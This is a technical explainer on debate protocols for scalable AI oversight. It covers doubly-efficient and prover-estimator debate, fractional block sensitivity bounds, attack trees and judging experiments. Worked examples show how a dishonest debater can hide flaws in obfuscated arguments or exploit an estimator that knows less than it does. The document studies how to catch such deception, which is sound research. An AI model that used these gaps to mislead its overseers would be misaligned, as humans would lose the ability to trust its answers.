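The honest side can always win, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. If the final result is wrong, at least one step does not follow from the results before it, and Bob can find that step by redoing the calculation. If every step is right, the judge will uphold whichever one Bob names.

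The rules are "doubly efficient" because they limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For an argument with T steps, the honest debater's work is on the order of T log T, little more than it takes to go through the argument once. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. A language model could therefore draft a long contract, and a person would need to judge only a few sentences of it.

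Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which Alice states where the calculation stands at the halfway point instead of writing everything out for the judge. Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. For 1,000 steps, this takes about ten rounds. The prime-counting debate used the same halving, and here Bob knows which half to choose because he has run the whole calculation himself.

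### Steps that need human judgement

People often disagree about whether a step is right. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and she must leave out any study with clear methodological flaws. When she leaves one out, she states how likely a person is to agree that it is flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, several people judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

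The number of human judgements this takes grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final result is to those judgements. If the probability of each human judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by less than K percentage points. In the worst case, K is about as large as the number of steps, and asking people about every step would take fewer judgements. Even when K is 1, the published rules require about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. The theorem is useful for showing how the number of judgements grows, but it isn't a practical procedure.

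### Why the debaters have to cover everything

The judge can skip nearly all of the argument only because the debaters work through it. Alice has to produce every step, and Bob may have to check every step to find the wrong one. Both also have to predict what a person would say about each step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that this may overestimate the models' ability.

This is manageable for 1,000 steps, but a decomposition tree only three levels deep can have nearly a million claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could settle such a tree with one human judgement, but the debaters' work would still grow with the size of the whole tree. They consider this infeasible in most cases.

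Doubly-efficient debate therefore deals with obfuscated arguments by excluding any argument too long for the debaters to check. It saves human time but is still subject to the limit that Barnes and Christiano described.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* goes back to recursive debate, where the debaters expand only one branch, but changes what the opponent has to do. Alice, the *prover*, defends an answer. Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely each of her claims is to be true. Bob starts with a probability for Alice's main claim, and each round then goes as follows:

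1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she considers wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim in the next round.

In naive recursive debate, Bob picks the subclaim, so he has to know where the flaw is. Under these rules, Bob gives a probability for each subclaim and Alice picks the one where she thinks his estimate is wrong. For example, a code reviewer who sees a program crammed into one giant function may be sure that it has bugs without being able to point to any. The reviewer can assign low probabilities to the programmer's claims, and the programmer then has to show that a particular probability is too low.

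The score for each round compares Bob's old and new estimates:

reward for Alice = w × s × (p′ − p)

Here p is the probability Bob already gave for the current claim, and p′ is the probability of that claim implied by his new estimates for its subclaims. The value of s is +1 if Alice said p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she accepted p. In the last round, the judge rules on the current claim directly, and p′ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.

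The weight w grows by a fixed factor each round, so one success late in the debate outweighs any earlier losses. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's initial estimate, which gives her a reason to answer correctly even if she never catches Bob in a mistake.

### Why the estimator wins when nobody can find the flaw

Suppose again that exactly one of the 1,000 steps is wrong, and that both debaters know this but not which one. Alice nevertheless claims that it is correct, and splits it into blocks of 100 steps, then 10, then single steps. Bob can spread his doubt evenly:

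| Current claim | Bob's probability for it | His probability for each of its ten parts |
|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 steps are right | 0% | 90% |
| a block of 100 steps is right | 90% | 99% |
| a block of 10 steps is right | 99% | 99.9% |
| one step is right | 99.9% | none, since the judge checks the step |

Bob also has to say how the probabilities depend on one another. In the first round, he says exactly one of the ten blocks is wrong, so the chance that all ten are right is 0%, which matches his first estimate. (If he had treated the blocks as independent, ten chances of 90% would have implied a 35% chance that the whole calculation is right, and Alice could have scored by saying his 0% was too low.) His estimates match in the later rounds too, so Alice earns nothing until the judge rules.

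At the end, Alice can say that 99.9% is too low. Leaving out the weight, she gains 0.001 if the step is right and loses 0.999 if it is wrong:

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

If she says it is too high, her average is again zero. She can't gain from the flaw because she doesn't know where it is either.

The score in a single debate can differ sharply from the average. An Alice who always says "too low" finishes slightly ahead in 999 of every 1,000 debates, even though her claim is false, so declaring her the winner whenever her score is positive would almost always give the wrong verdict. The scores work as training rewards because they add up over many debates, but the score from one path can't serve as the verdict on the whole argument.

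Even if Alice cannot locate the flaw, she may know, for example, that errors are more common in the later steps. Bob's probabilities must reflect this, or she could choose a late step and say that its probability is too high. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that suitable probabilities exist by starting with uninformative ones and improving them in stages. Each stage checks for a pattern in Alice's choices that exposes Bob's errors, then adjusts his probabilities to remove her advantage. This takes few enough stages that Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice to produce the final probabilities.

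Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the correct answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but training would have to find one by other means. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jacob Pfau suggested that this kind of existence result might be too weak to matter in practice.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts:

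- **Completeness.** If Alice is honest, can split the problem in a stable way, and can answer every subclaim that arises, she can secure a minimum reward whatever Bob does. A split is *stable* if small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much.
- **Soundness.** If Alice gives wrong answers, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep her average reward low. This holds even if her splits are unstable and her subclaims are too hard for either debater.

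As an example of completeness, suppose Alice claims that the bearing is within its limit because most of nine surveys are sound, and all nine are in fact sound. Bob dishonestly gives the main claim 0%. To be consistent, he must also claim that at least five surveys are unsound, so he must give at least one survey a probability of 44% or less. Alice picks that survey and says "too low". If the judge then finds the survey sound, Alice gains at least 0.56 before weighting. If the survey needs a further split, Bob can either keep lying until the judge rules or switch to honest estimates, which would contradict his earlier low estimate and let Alice score on the difference.

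Soundness holds only on average over the questions used in training. Bob may be badly wrong about a particular question, as long as Alice can't predict his errors well enough to gain from them overall. The theorem implies that training gives Alice an incentive to answer nearly all questions correctly, but a debate may still fail to expose a wrong answer to a given question.

The guarantee also applies to a particular kind of equilibrium, a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best response. The order matters because the proof builds Bob's strategy from Alice's by repeatedly running copies of her. If she changed her strategy afterwards, she might find errors in his probabilities that she had missed. Li and colleagues argue that this kind of equilibrium is harder to reach in training, and their later rules guarantee honesty on every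 question without requiring Alice to commit first.

In principle, Alice's average reward also shows whether training has worked. If honest, stable arguments are available, she can earn at least a known amount, and she can't earn that much against a good Bob if she often answers wrongly. But a high reward is reassuring only if Bob is good, because Alice would also score well against a Bob who has never learned to doubt the claims he should. This is the exploration problem that Buhl and colleagues describe.

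### When the prover knows more than the estimator

A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge, as two copies of one model might. He suggested letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or the material she is working from, and acknowledged that the guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

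Suppose five of the nine surveys are unsound, so Alice's claim is false. Bob knows that five are unsound but not which ones, so he gives each survey a 44% chance of being sound. If Alice doesn't know which ones either, her average gain is zero whichever survey she picks. If she does know, she picks a sound one, says Bob's estimate is too low, and gains 0.56 every time. An honest Alice gained the same amount when her claim was true and Bob denied it. Prover-estimator debate therefore protects against flaws that neither side can find, but not against flaws that the prover is hiding.

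### Stability and the 2026 correction

In July 2026, a revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* corrected an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint and changed the definition of stability. The earlier definition used conditional probabilities, meaning Bob's probability for each subclaim given particular answers to the subclaims before it. Under the earlier rules, a program drew those answers at random according to Bob's estimates, and the debate continued with the resulting conditional probability.

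Conditional probabilities can cause trouble even in a claim with only two steps. Suppose both steps must be right, but one is wrong and neither debater knows which. The sensible estimate is that each step has a 50% chance of being right, with no chance that both are. If the program draws "right" for the first step, Bob's conditional probability for the second is 0%. If it draws "wrong", his probability is 100%. But the draw doesn't depend on which step is actually wrong, so the second step still has a 50% chance of being right. Alice can pick the second step, say "too low" if the draw was "right" or "too high" if it was "wrong", and gain 0.5 on average while defending a false claim.

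Bob could avoid this by giving the second step 50% after either draw. But his estimates would then imply a 25% chance that both steps are right, which he knows is impossible.

The problem disappears if the debate continues with each step's overall probability, which is 50% whatever the draw. Li and colleagues also work with overall probabilities, and they call the stability needed for prover-estimator debate equivalent to their own measure. An argument is stable if Bob can't deny its conclusion without badly misjudging the overall probability of at least one subclaim. In the survey example, he had to be off by at least 56 percentage points on at least one subclaim. With 1,000 steps that must all be right, he can deny the conclusion while being off by only 0.1 percentage points on each.

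### Finding stable arguments

According to Brown-Cohen and Irving, an argument can be made stable if every basic claim has enough independent evidence behind it. The method replaces each human judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence, so that a few mistakes don't matter. John von Neumann used the same idea in the 1950s to design reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

The rules don't check that the evidence is independent. If all nine surveyors used the same miscalibrated gauge, their surveys would agree and a false claim could pass. Brown-Cohen and Irving say the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because a dishonest prover's unstable argument still fails. But when voting provides the stability, safety depends on the evidence being independent. Someone has to know how the surveys were done, and it is an open question how well a human judge can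 determine that.

Some questions may have no obvious independent evidence. Pfau gives the example of asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau is unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

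### Correct arguments that fail

Now suppose all 1,000 steps are right and Alice knows it. A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates as before, starting with 0% for the whole calculation and ending with 99.9% for a single step. Alice says "too low" and gains 0.001. In the flawed calculation, a lying Alice gained the same amount in 999 out of 1,000 debates.

The judge would need about 1,000 debates on randomly chosen steps to tell an obfuscated argument from a sound one with the same structure, and by then the judge could have checked every step. The estimates that keep the judge from accepting the obfuscated argument therefore also keep the judge from accepting the sound one.

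| Argument | Full-graph verdict | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, all right | accept | accept | not established |
| 1,000 steps, one wrong in an unknown place | reject | reject | not established |
| most of nine surveys, all sound | accept | accept | accept |

The verdicts for doubly-efficient debate assume that the debaters can check the whole argument, and the "accept" for prover-estimator debate assumes that Alice is well trained. "Not established" means that Alice can't earn a useful reward with that argument. It doesn't mean that the verdict on the full graph is "reject", and a judge who read it that way would wrongly reject the first calculation. Alice might still establish the claim with a different argument, such as several independent load tests. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) relies on a similar robustness to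 verify a computation with one prover and no opponent.

Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not much change how serious people consider the obfuscated arguments problem to be. She had always seen it as a completeness problem. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that also throws away honest arguments. She read the 2025 definition of stability as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right, and she didn't think the protocol solved the original examples. Pfau disagreed about the work's significance, because he expected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that they threaten only completeness.

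Barnes hoped for rules that could distinguish two kinds of fragile argument. In the first, such as the proof behind the primality test, the debaters would quickly find any error. In the second, such as the argument that RSA-2048 has no factors, they would have no idea where to look. When an argument has no error, prover-estimator debate gives the honest side no credit for being able to find one if it existed.

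## How many paths are needed to catch a false claim

A judge can't determine whether a claim is true from the score of one prover-estimator debate. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published rules under which each path ends in a win or a loss. Under these rules, an honest debater with a suitable argument never loses, and a dishonest one loses with a probability no lower than a known minimum. The judge can therefore repeat the debate on the same question until a false answer would almost certainly have lost. The number of repeats depends on how few wrong subclaims are enough to overturn the claim above them.

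### Measuring how easily errors can hide

Suppose Alice claims that the literature supports a statistical assumption because 66 of the 99 papers on it are correct and support it. If there is no such majority, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking one that does not qualify. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers, his chance could be as low as 1 in 50.

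*Fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ, extends this calculation to any rule for combining subclaims. Start with Alice's answers to the q subclaims. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims for which reversing all her answers would reverse the answer to the claim above. In the example, any 17 of the 66 papers form a sensitive block. Now give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total is ρ:

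ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ over the members of B is at least 1 for every sensitive block B

Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, and the other 33 get zero. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so the condition holds, and the total weight is 66/17, or about 3.88.

To check that no smaller total would work, we can put weights on the blocks instead. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B of zero or more, and the blocks that contain any one subclaim may have a total weight of at most 1. The largest possible total is also ρ:

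ρ = max Σ w_B, where Σ w_B over the blocks containing i is at most 1 for every subclaim i

These two problems are *dual* linear programs, which always have the same optimum. In the example, we spread weight evenly over all the sets of 17 papers until each of the 66 papers has a total of 1. Each set has 17 members, so 17 times the total weight equals 66, and the total weight is again 66/17.

| Papers Alice claims, out of 99 | Fewest that must be false if she is wrong | ρ |
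|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

For a two-thirds majority among a very large number of papers, ρ is 4, the figure that Li and colleagues use.

When the rule is AND and Alice claims that all n subclaims are true, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = n. If she claims that the AND is false because one particular subclaim is false, Bob needs to look only at that subclaim, so ρ = 1. ρ therefore depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule.

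The measure comes from research on how much of an input one must read to evaluate a function. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, introduced it at about the same time as Avishay Tal. If every weight has to be 0 or 1, the subclaims with weight 1 form a certificate, meaning that no change outside them can reverse the answer. A certificate for a majority of 99 papers needs 50 papers, however large the majority is. Fractional weights let a checker spread its checks over more subclaims and accept some risk of missing an error. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, explain that ρ is never larger than the size of the smallest certificate. Up to a constant factor, ρ also equals the number of answers a random checker must read to reject a wrong set of answers at least half the time.

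### The rules of the debate

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, a depth d and a limit on ρ. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one. If the rule doesn't turn those answers into the answer she gave for the current claim, she loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. If it is above the limit, she loses.
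4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, choosing subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the total weight. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer, and Bob wins if not.

With a limit of 4, Alice has to claim at least 66 of the 99 papers. If she claims 65, ρ is 65/16, or about 4.06, and she loses at once.

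Bob only needs to understand how the subclaims combine, not which papers are sound or even whether Alice is lying. In the prime-counting debate, by contrast, he had to know which half of the range had the false count. Bob's calculation here is easy because a majority rule treats all papers alike. It could be slow for a less regular rule, since 99 subclaims have 2⁹⁹ possible subsets.

Alice has the harder job. At every level, she must find a split within the limit and answer every subclaim correctly. In a three-level debate with 99 subclaims per level, that means 297 correct answers on each path. If she can do this, she wins every time.

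### Why one path can catch a lie

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, but her split passes the checks in steps 2 and 3. Li and colleagues' proof then takes three steps:

1. At least one of her answers to the subclaims is wrong. If they were all correct, the rule would have returned the correct answer to the current claim.
2. Her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would reverse the result.
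3. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

Alice must now defend another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, the probability that she is still defending a wrong answer, or has already lost, is at least ρ⁻ᵈ. If she is still defending one, a person judges the last subclaim and disagrees with her. So one path catches a false main claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, whatever strategy Alice uses. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this bound holds for each individual question.

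For three levels with 99 subclaims each and a limit of 4, the probability that one path catches a false claim is at least 1/64, or about 1.6%. An honest Alice never loses, so the judge can reject her claim after a single loss. If her claim is false, the probability that she wins N paths in a row is at most (63/64)ᴺ.

| Paths | Chance of catching a false claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1.6% |
| 64 | at least 63% |
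| 191 | at least 95% |
| 293 | at least 99% |

The whole tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom, but 191 paths are enough because a false claim in this tree depends on many wrong answers. To support a false claim with 66 papers, Alice must give wrong answers about at least 17 of them. Each of those 17 needs at least 17 wrong answers below it, and so does each of the 289 at the next level. That makes at least 4,913 wrong answers at the bottom, among the 287,496 that Bob might reach. The flawed 1,000-step calculation about the bridge had only one. Barnes and Christiano had already noted that a random search can work when it takes many flaws to overturn an argument, and ρ measures how well it works.

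A judge may not need a debater to estimate a single majority vote. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), which tests a related method on majority votes over small parts of images, points out that the judge could estimate such a vote by sampling about as many parts directly. Alice's answers are more useful in a deeper tree. Without them, a judge who sampled 20 papers, 20 subclaims for each paper and 20 more below each subclaim would need to make 8,000 judgments.

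### An argument in which every step must be right

Now suppose each claim is the AND of 10 subclaims and the tree again has three levels. If Alice claims that everything is true, ρ is 10 at each level, so ρᵈ is 1,000, which is also the number of claims at the bottom of the tree. If one of those claims is false, a random path has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it. A 95% chance of detection would take 2,995 random paths, about three times the number of checks needed to cover every bottom claim once, because random paths often end at the same claim.

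With a limit of 4, Alice would lose this debate immediately even if all 1,000 bottom claims were true. Li and colleagues consider this limit natural for questions that depend on fuzzy human judgment. They argue that we should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on many such judgments and fails if any one of them changes. That is a good reason to distrust a case built on 50 of 99 papers, but a weaker reason to distrust a long proof whose author has checked every step.

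Raising the limit to 10 would let Alice make this argument and rely on 55 of 99 papers instead of 66. But it would also raise the number of paths in a three-level debate from 191 to 2,995.

### No other rules can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that about ρᵈ judgments are necessary if the only way to find out what a person would say is to ask. They assume a checker that sees the whole tree, has Bob's honest help, and can choose each question after hearing the earlier answers. Only the number of judgments, m, is limited.

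Suppose that with the correct answers, ρ is at least some fixed value at every node. For any such checker, one can then construct a different set of human judgments that reverses the main answer but changes the checker's probability of accepting it by at most m/ρᵈ. A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases therefore needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

95% reliability therefore requires at least 58 judgments when ρᵈ is 64, and at least 900 for the AND tree. The majority example uses 191 paths, less than four times the minimum.

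To prove this, we choose a sensitive block B at random, with probability proportional to its weight w_B. Each subclaim has at most a 1/ρ chance of being in the chosen block, so on average the block contains at most a fraction 1/ρ of the checker's questions, and at least one block must contain no more than that. If we reverse the answers in that block, the checker can notice only by asking about one of its members. Repeating the construction inside each subclaim of the block reduces the fraction by another factor of ρ at every level.

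Fractional weights are used because they allow multiplying across levels. An older measure, *block sensitivity*, counts the largest number of non-overlapping sensitive blocks. Gilmer and colleagues show that when functions are nested, this measure can grow faster than the product of their block sensitivities, correcting earlier papers that had missed this. In their example, a function of six variables has a block sensitivity of 4, but repeatedly nesting it inside itself multiplies the measure by about 4.5 per level. Fractional block sensitivity never grows faster than the product.

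The lower bound is on the total number of judgments that Bob and the judge need. If Bob can accurately predict people's judgments, he can explore the 191 paths privately and show the judge only a path on which Alice's answer is wrong. A person then makes one judgment, but Bob still has to do the search. Doubly-efficient debate divides the work in a similar way.

### Attack trees

Li and colleagues do not discuss attack graphs. What follows extends their argument to attack graphs and is not a published result.

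Suppose every argument in a tree has b attackers, except at the bottom, where a person can judge whether each argument stands. The bottom is 2m levels below the thesis, and no argument appears twice. An argument stands exactly when all its attackers fall, so ρ depends on what Alice claims about it:

- **The argument stands.** Alice claims that all b attackers fall. A mistake about any one of them would reverse the result, so ρ = b.
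- **The argument falls.** Alice claims that at least one attacker stands. Bob can put all his weight on one of those attackers, so ρ = 1.

Suppose Alice claims that the thesis stands. Bob picks one of its b attackers, all of which Alice says fall. He then follows an attacker of that argument that Alice says stands, and so on. Li and colleagues' proof works one level at a time, so we can multiply the values of ρ even when they differ between levels. Over 2m levels, the product is bᵐ, which is the number of ends in a proof that the thesis stands. The lower bound extends to this case in the same way.

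With three attackers per argument and ten levels, the tree has 59,049 ends and the product is 243. A random path catches a false claim with probability at least 1/243, so 727 paths give at least a 95% chance of catching it. Reading the 243 ends of the proof would settle the question with certainty, so random sampling saves nothing compared with reading a full proof. This is because one standing attacker defeats an argument, just as one false subclaim makes an AND false.

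A judge who assumes that the honest debater wins needs to read only one path, so in this tree the judge can skip the other 242 ends of the proof.

In the bridge graph, Alice might claim that T stands because D1 defeats A1 and D2 defeats A2. Bob picks A1 or A2 with equal probability. If he picks A2, the debate reaches D2, the claim that the sensor was faulty. A judge who knows about the survey by hand rejects D2. At least one of five random paths would expose the false claim with a probability of about 97%.

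But this works only if Alice lists both attackers. If she mentions only A1, ρ is 1 and Bob follows T, A1, D1 every time. The judge could repeat the debate 191 times and hear the same misleading argument each time. Li and colleagues' theorem rules this out by requiring every split to be valid. In an attack graph, this means the list of attackers must be complete, which a judge who has never heard of the sensor can't check.

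### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) studies how much of a debate the judge has to read when the debaters are all-powerful. It defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict. The debaters know the whole input, and the transcript can be much longer than the part that the judge reads.

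Their basic method applies the rules of doubly-efficient debate to a calculation with s logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes out every gate's output, and Bob names a faulty gate, or points to the final output if it goes against Alice. The judge reads the location Bob gives, which takes log₂ s bits, then the gate's output and two inputs, or log₂ s + 3 bits in total. For a calculation with 1,024 gates, the judge reads 13 bits.

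The method also works on the judge's own reasoning. After a long debate that the judge would normally read in full, Alice can write out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob can name a wrong step. The judge then checks only that step. With this idea, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the computer use a polynomial-length piece of advice that depends only on n. The theorem adds to Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result by showing that the judge needs to read very little of the debate.

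The judge can't read much less than log₂ n bits. If the judge reads ℓ bits and chooses each one after seeing the previous ones, there are fewer than 2ᶫ positions the judge could ever look at. If the answer can depend on all n bits of the input, 2ᶫ must be larger than n. Random choices help very little, since a judge who uses them and may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

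For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge reads about 20 bits, however complex the problem is. That figure is close to the minimum, but the number of bits their method needs grows slowly with the size of the calculation. The judge reads 23 bits for a calculation with a million gates and 43 for one with a trillion.

These small numbers depend on Bob knowing which gate is wrong. If he can find the error in a calculation of 1,000 steps that must all be right, the judge reads about 13 bits. If checking each step takes human judgment that nobody can predict, the October lower bound is about 900 judgments for 95% reliability. The 13 bits cover only what the judge reads after an opponent with unlimited computing power has found the flaw, while the 900 judgments include the work of finding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and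 questions that require human judgment as open problems.

### Repeated questions and disputed rules

The lower bound of ρᵈ applies only if all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different. Li and colleagues give the example of an AND whose subclaims are all the same question, so one judgment settles the AND however many subclaims it has.

Arguments often repeat in attack graphs, because one argument may answer many objections. The winning strategy in Caminada and Dunne's 40-argument graph has 1,024 branches. If each branch ended in a different argument, checking the thesis would take close to 1,024 judgments, but the branches share arguments, and the grounded discussion game settles the thesis in 80 moves. When branches share arguments, then, a large bᵐ doesn't show that a judge needs many paths.

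Both the upper and lower bounds depend on everyone accepting the rule for combining subclaims. In the example about papers, suppose journals have rejected most studies that found the opposite. All 66 papers could then be correct even though the assumption is unjustified. Bob would have no false answer to find, because the mistake is in the majority rule. Li and colleagues let the rule reject splits that a person can't easily verify, but this may also exclude correct arguments.

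People may also disagree about the subclaims. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming. Splitting up a question still helps if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often they do in AI alignment research.

### When the human judge makes mistakes

Li and colleagues treat the human's answer to each bottom question as correct by definition. A real judge sometimes makes mistakes, and checking more paths makes it more likely that a mistake will affect the result. If the judge is wrong about 1% of bottom claims, an honest Alice loses at least once over 191 paths with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁹¹, or about 85%. A rule that rejects her claim after one loss would then reject most honest answers.

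The judge could instead look at how often Alice loses. If the errors are independent, an honest Alice loses about 1% of paths and a dishonest one at least 2.5%. Telling these rates apart with 95% reliability takes roughly 760 paths, four times as many as with a perfect judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for such mistakes in its guarantees for a person questioning a single model. Those guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

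Systematic errors are more dangerous because they don't average out. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, identifies them as a weak point of debate and looks for ways to reduce their effect. In the three-level majority tree, suppose every true claim has exactly 66 true subclaims. If people misjudge 4,913 bottom claims in the worst places, just 0.5% of the total, the main answer changes from true to false. The same number of errors scattered at random would almost certainly leave the answer unchanged.

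### Treating human judgment as a black box

The lower bound also assumes that the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgment only by asking questions, which computer scientists call *black-box* access. Without further structure, the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another, so an error can stay hidden until somebody asks about the right claim.

*How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, shows that a checker facing a single prover needs to ask only one question if the answers to all possible questions follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small fraction of points, so a prover who lies about one value has to lie almost everywhere to stay consistent. One can convert an ordinary database into such a polynomial, so the method might be useful for checking claims against a large collection of documents.

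For questions without such structure, they cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every calculation. As with AND, if the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore also give a method for calculations whose result stays the same whichever answers are wrong, as long as the wrong ones make up at most a small fraction ε of the total. The checker then needs on the order of 1/ε questions. Li and colleagues show that under this condition, giving every answer the same weight keeps ρ at or below about 1/ε. Their rules also cover cases where some answers matter more than others. The rules let Alice develop the argument during the debate, whereas Chen, Kalai and Xi need a complete description of the calculation at the start.

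Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can use the polynomial approach for human judgment, since that would amount to reading the code that implements the judgment. They suggest looking for weaker assumptions under which one judgment still provides information about others. They also suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their rules don't currently use. Any new rules of this kind would have to avoid the lower bound, which already covers the case of an honest Bob but counts every human judgment he uses.

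## Experiments that score partial verdicts against a known answer

The bounds on the number of paths treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. To measure how accurate real judges are, experimenters need questions with known answers, so that they can mark each ruling on partial information right or wrong. In most experiments, the known answer is a fact about the world or the recorded result of a vote. It is rarely a verdict computed from a whole argument graph.

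### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2018 with MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters see an image that the judge can't see. One names the true digit and the other a false one. They then take turns revealing one pixel each, always from the digit and not the black background, until the judge has four or six. The judge is a neural network trained to recognise digits from random selections of that many pixels. It picks whichever of the two named digits it rates as more likely. The complete answer is the image's true label.

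| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change its answer | Debate, liar commits to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% overstates what the debaters' choice of pixels adds, because the judge's task also changes. A judge working alone chooses among ten digits, but in the last column it chooses between two. The liar also gets an advantage, because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and the honest side had to win all nine. The middle column is a closer comparison, since the judge there chooses among all ten digits and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. In that column, debate added 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. Most of the remaining gain comes from the liar's commitment, which tells the honest debater which digit to rule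 out.

This is an easy case for debate. Both debaters see the whole image, so the honest one always has the facts it needs, and a revealed pixel can't be false. The debaters also have the judge's network, so before each move they can try out 10,000 continuations and check how the judge would rule on each, which no debater can do with a human judge. The results therefore show what near-optimal play achieves, but not that training would produce such play.

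Even so, the liar won on about one image in nine when six pixels were revealed. Its successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. An honest debater could have refuted that claim by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules allowed only pixels from the digit itself. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains the pattern.

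### Hidden texts and early stopping

Many later experiments hide a text, instead of an image, from the judge, and the complete answer is the correct option in a reading comprehension test. Debate's advantage seems to depend on hiding the text. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, debate without such an information gap does not significantly outperform asking the weaker judge model directly.

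A judge can also rule too early. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) describes an agent that gathers evidence in rounds until a judge model rates the evidence sufficient. On 101 scientific claims with known labels, a judge trained for the task stopped the agent after an average of 3.2 rounds of judging, and the final answers matched the labels 80% of the time. Two general-purpose models acting as judges stopped it after about 2.5 rounds, with 71% and 76% agreement. These results are consistent with early stopping lowering accuracy, although the trained judge may also have been better at recognising good evidence.

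### Models that read every argument but not the links

A judge who has read every argument may still miss the graph's verdict. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested language models on three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men* and 19 debates from Debatepedia, an online collection of arguments for and against proposals. Existing graphs of these debates show which arguments attack or support which others. The models received the text of the arguments in their original order, without the links, and had to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest.

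The complete answer was a ranking computed from the graph with a rule called QuAD. Each argument starts with a score of 0.5. Supporters raise the score and attackers lower it, and a strong attacker lowers it more than a weak one. In a graph with attacks only, the rule is:

score(a) = 0.5 × the product of (1 − score(b)) over all attackers b of a

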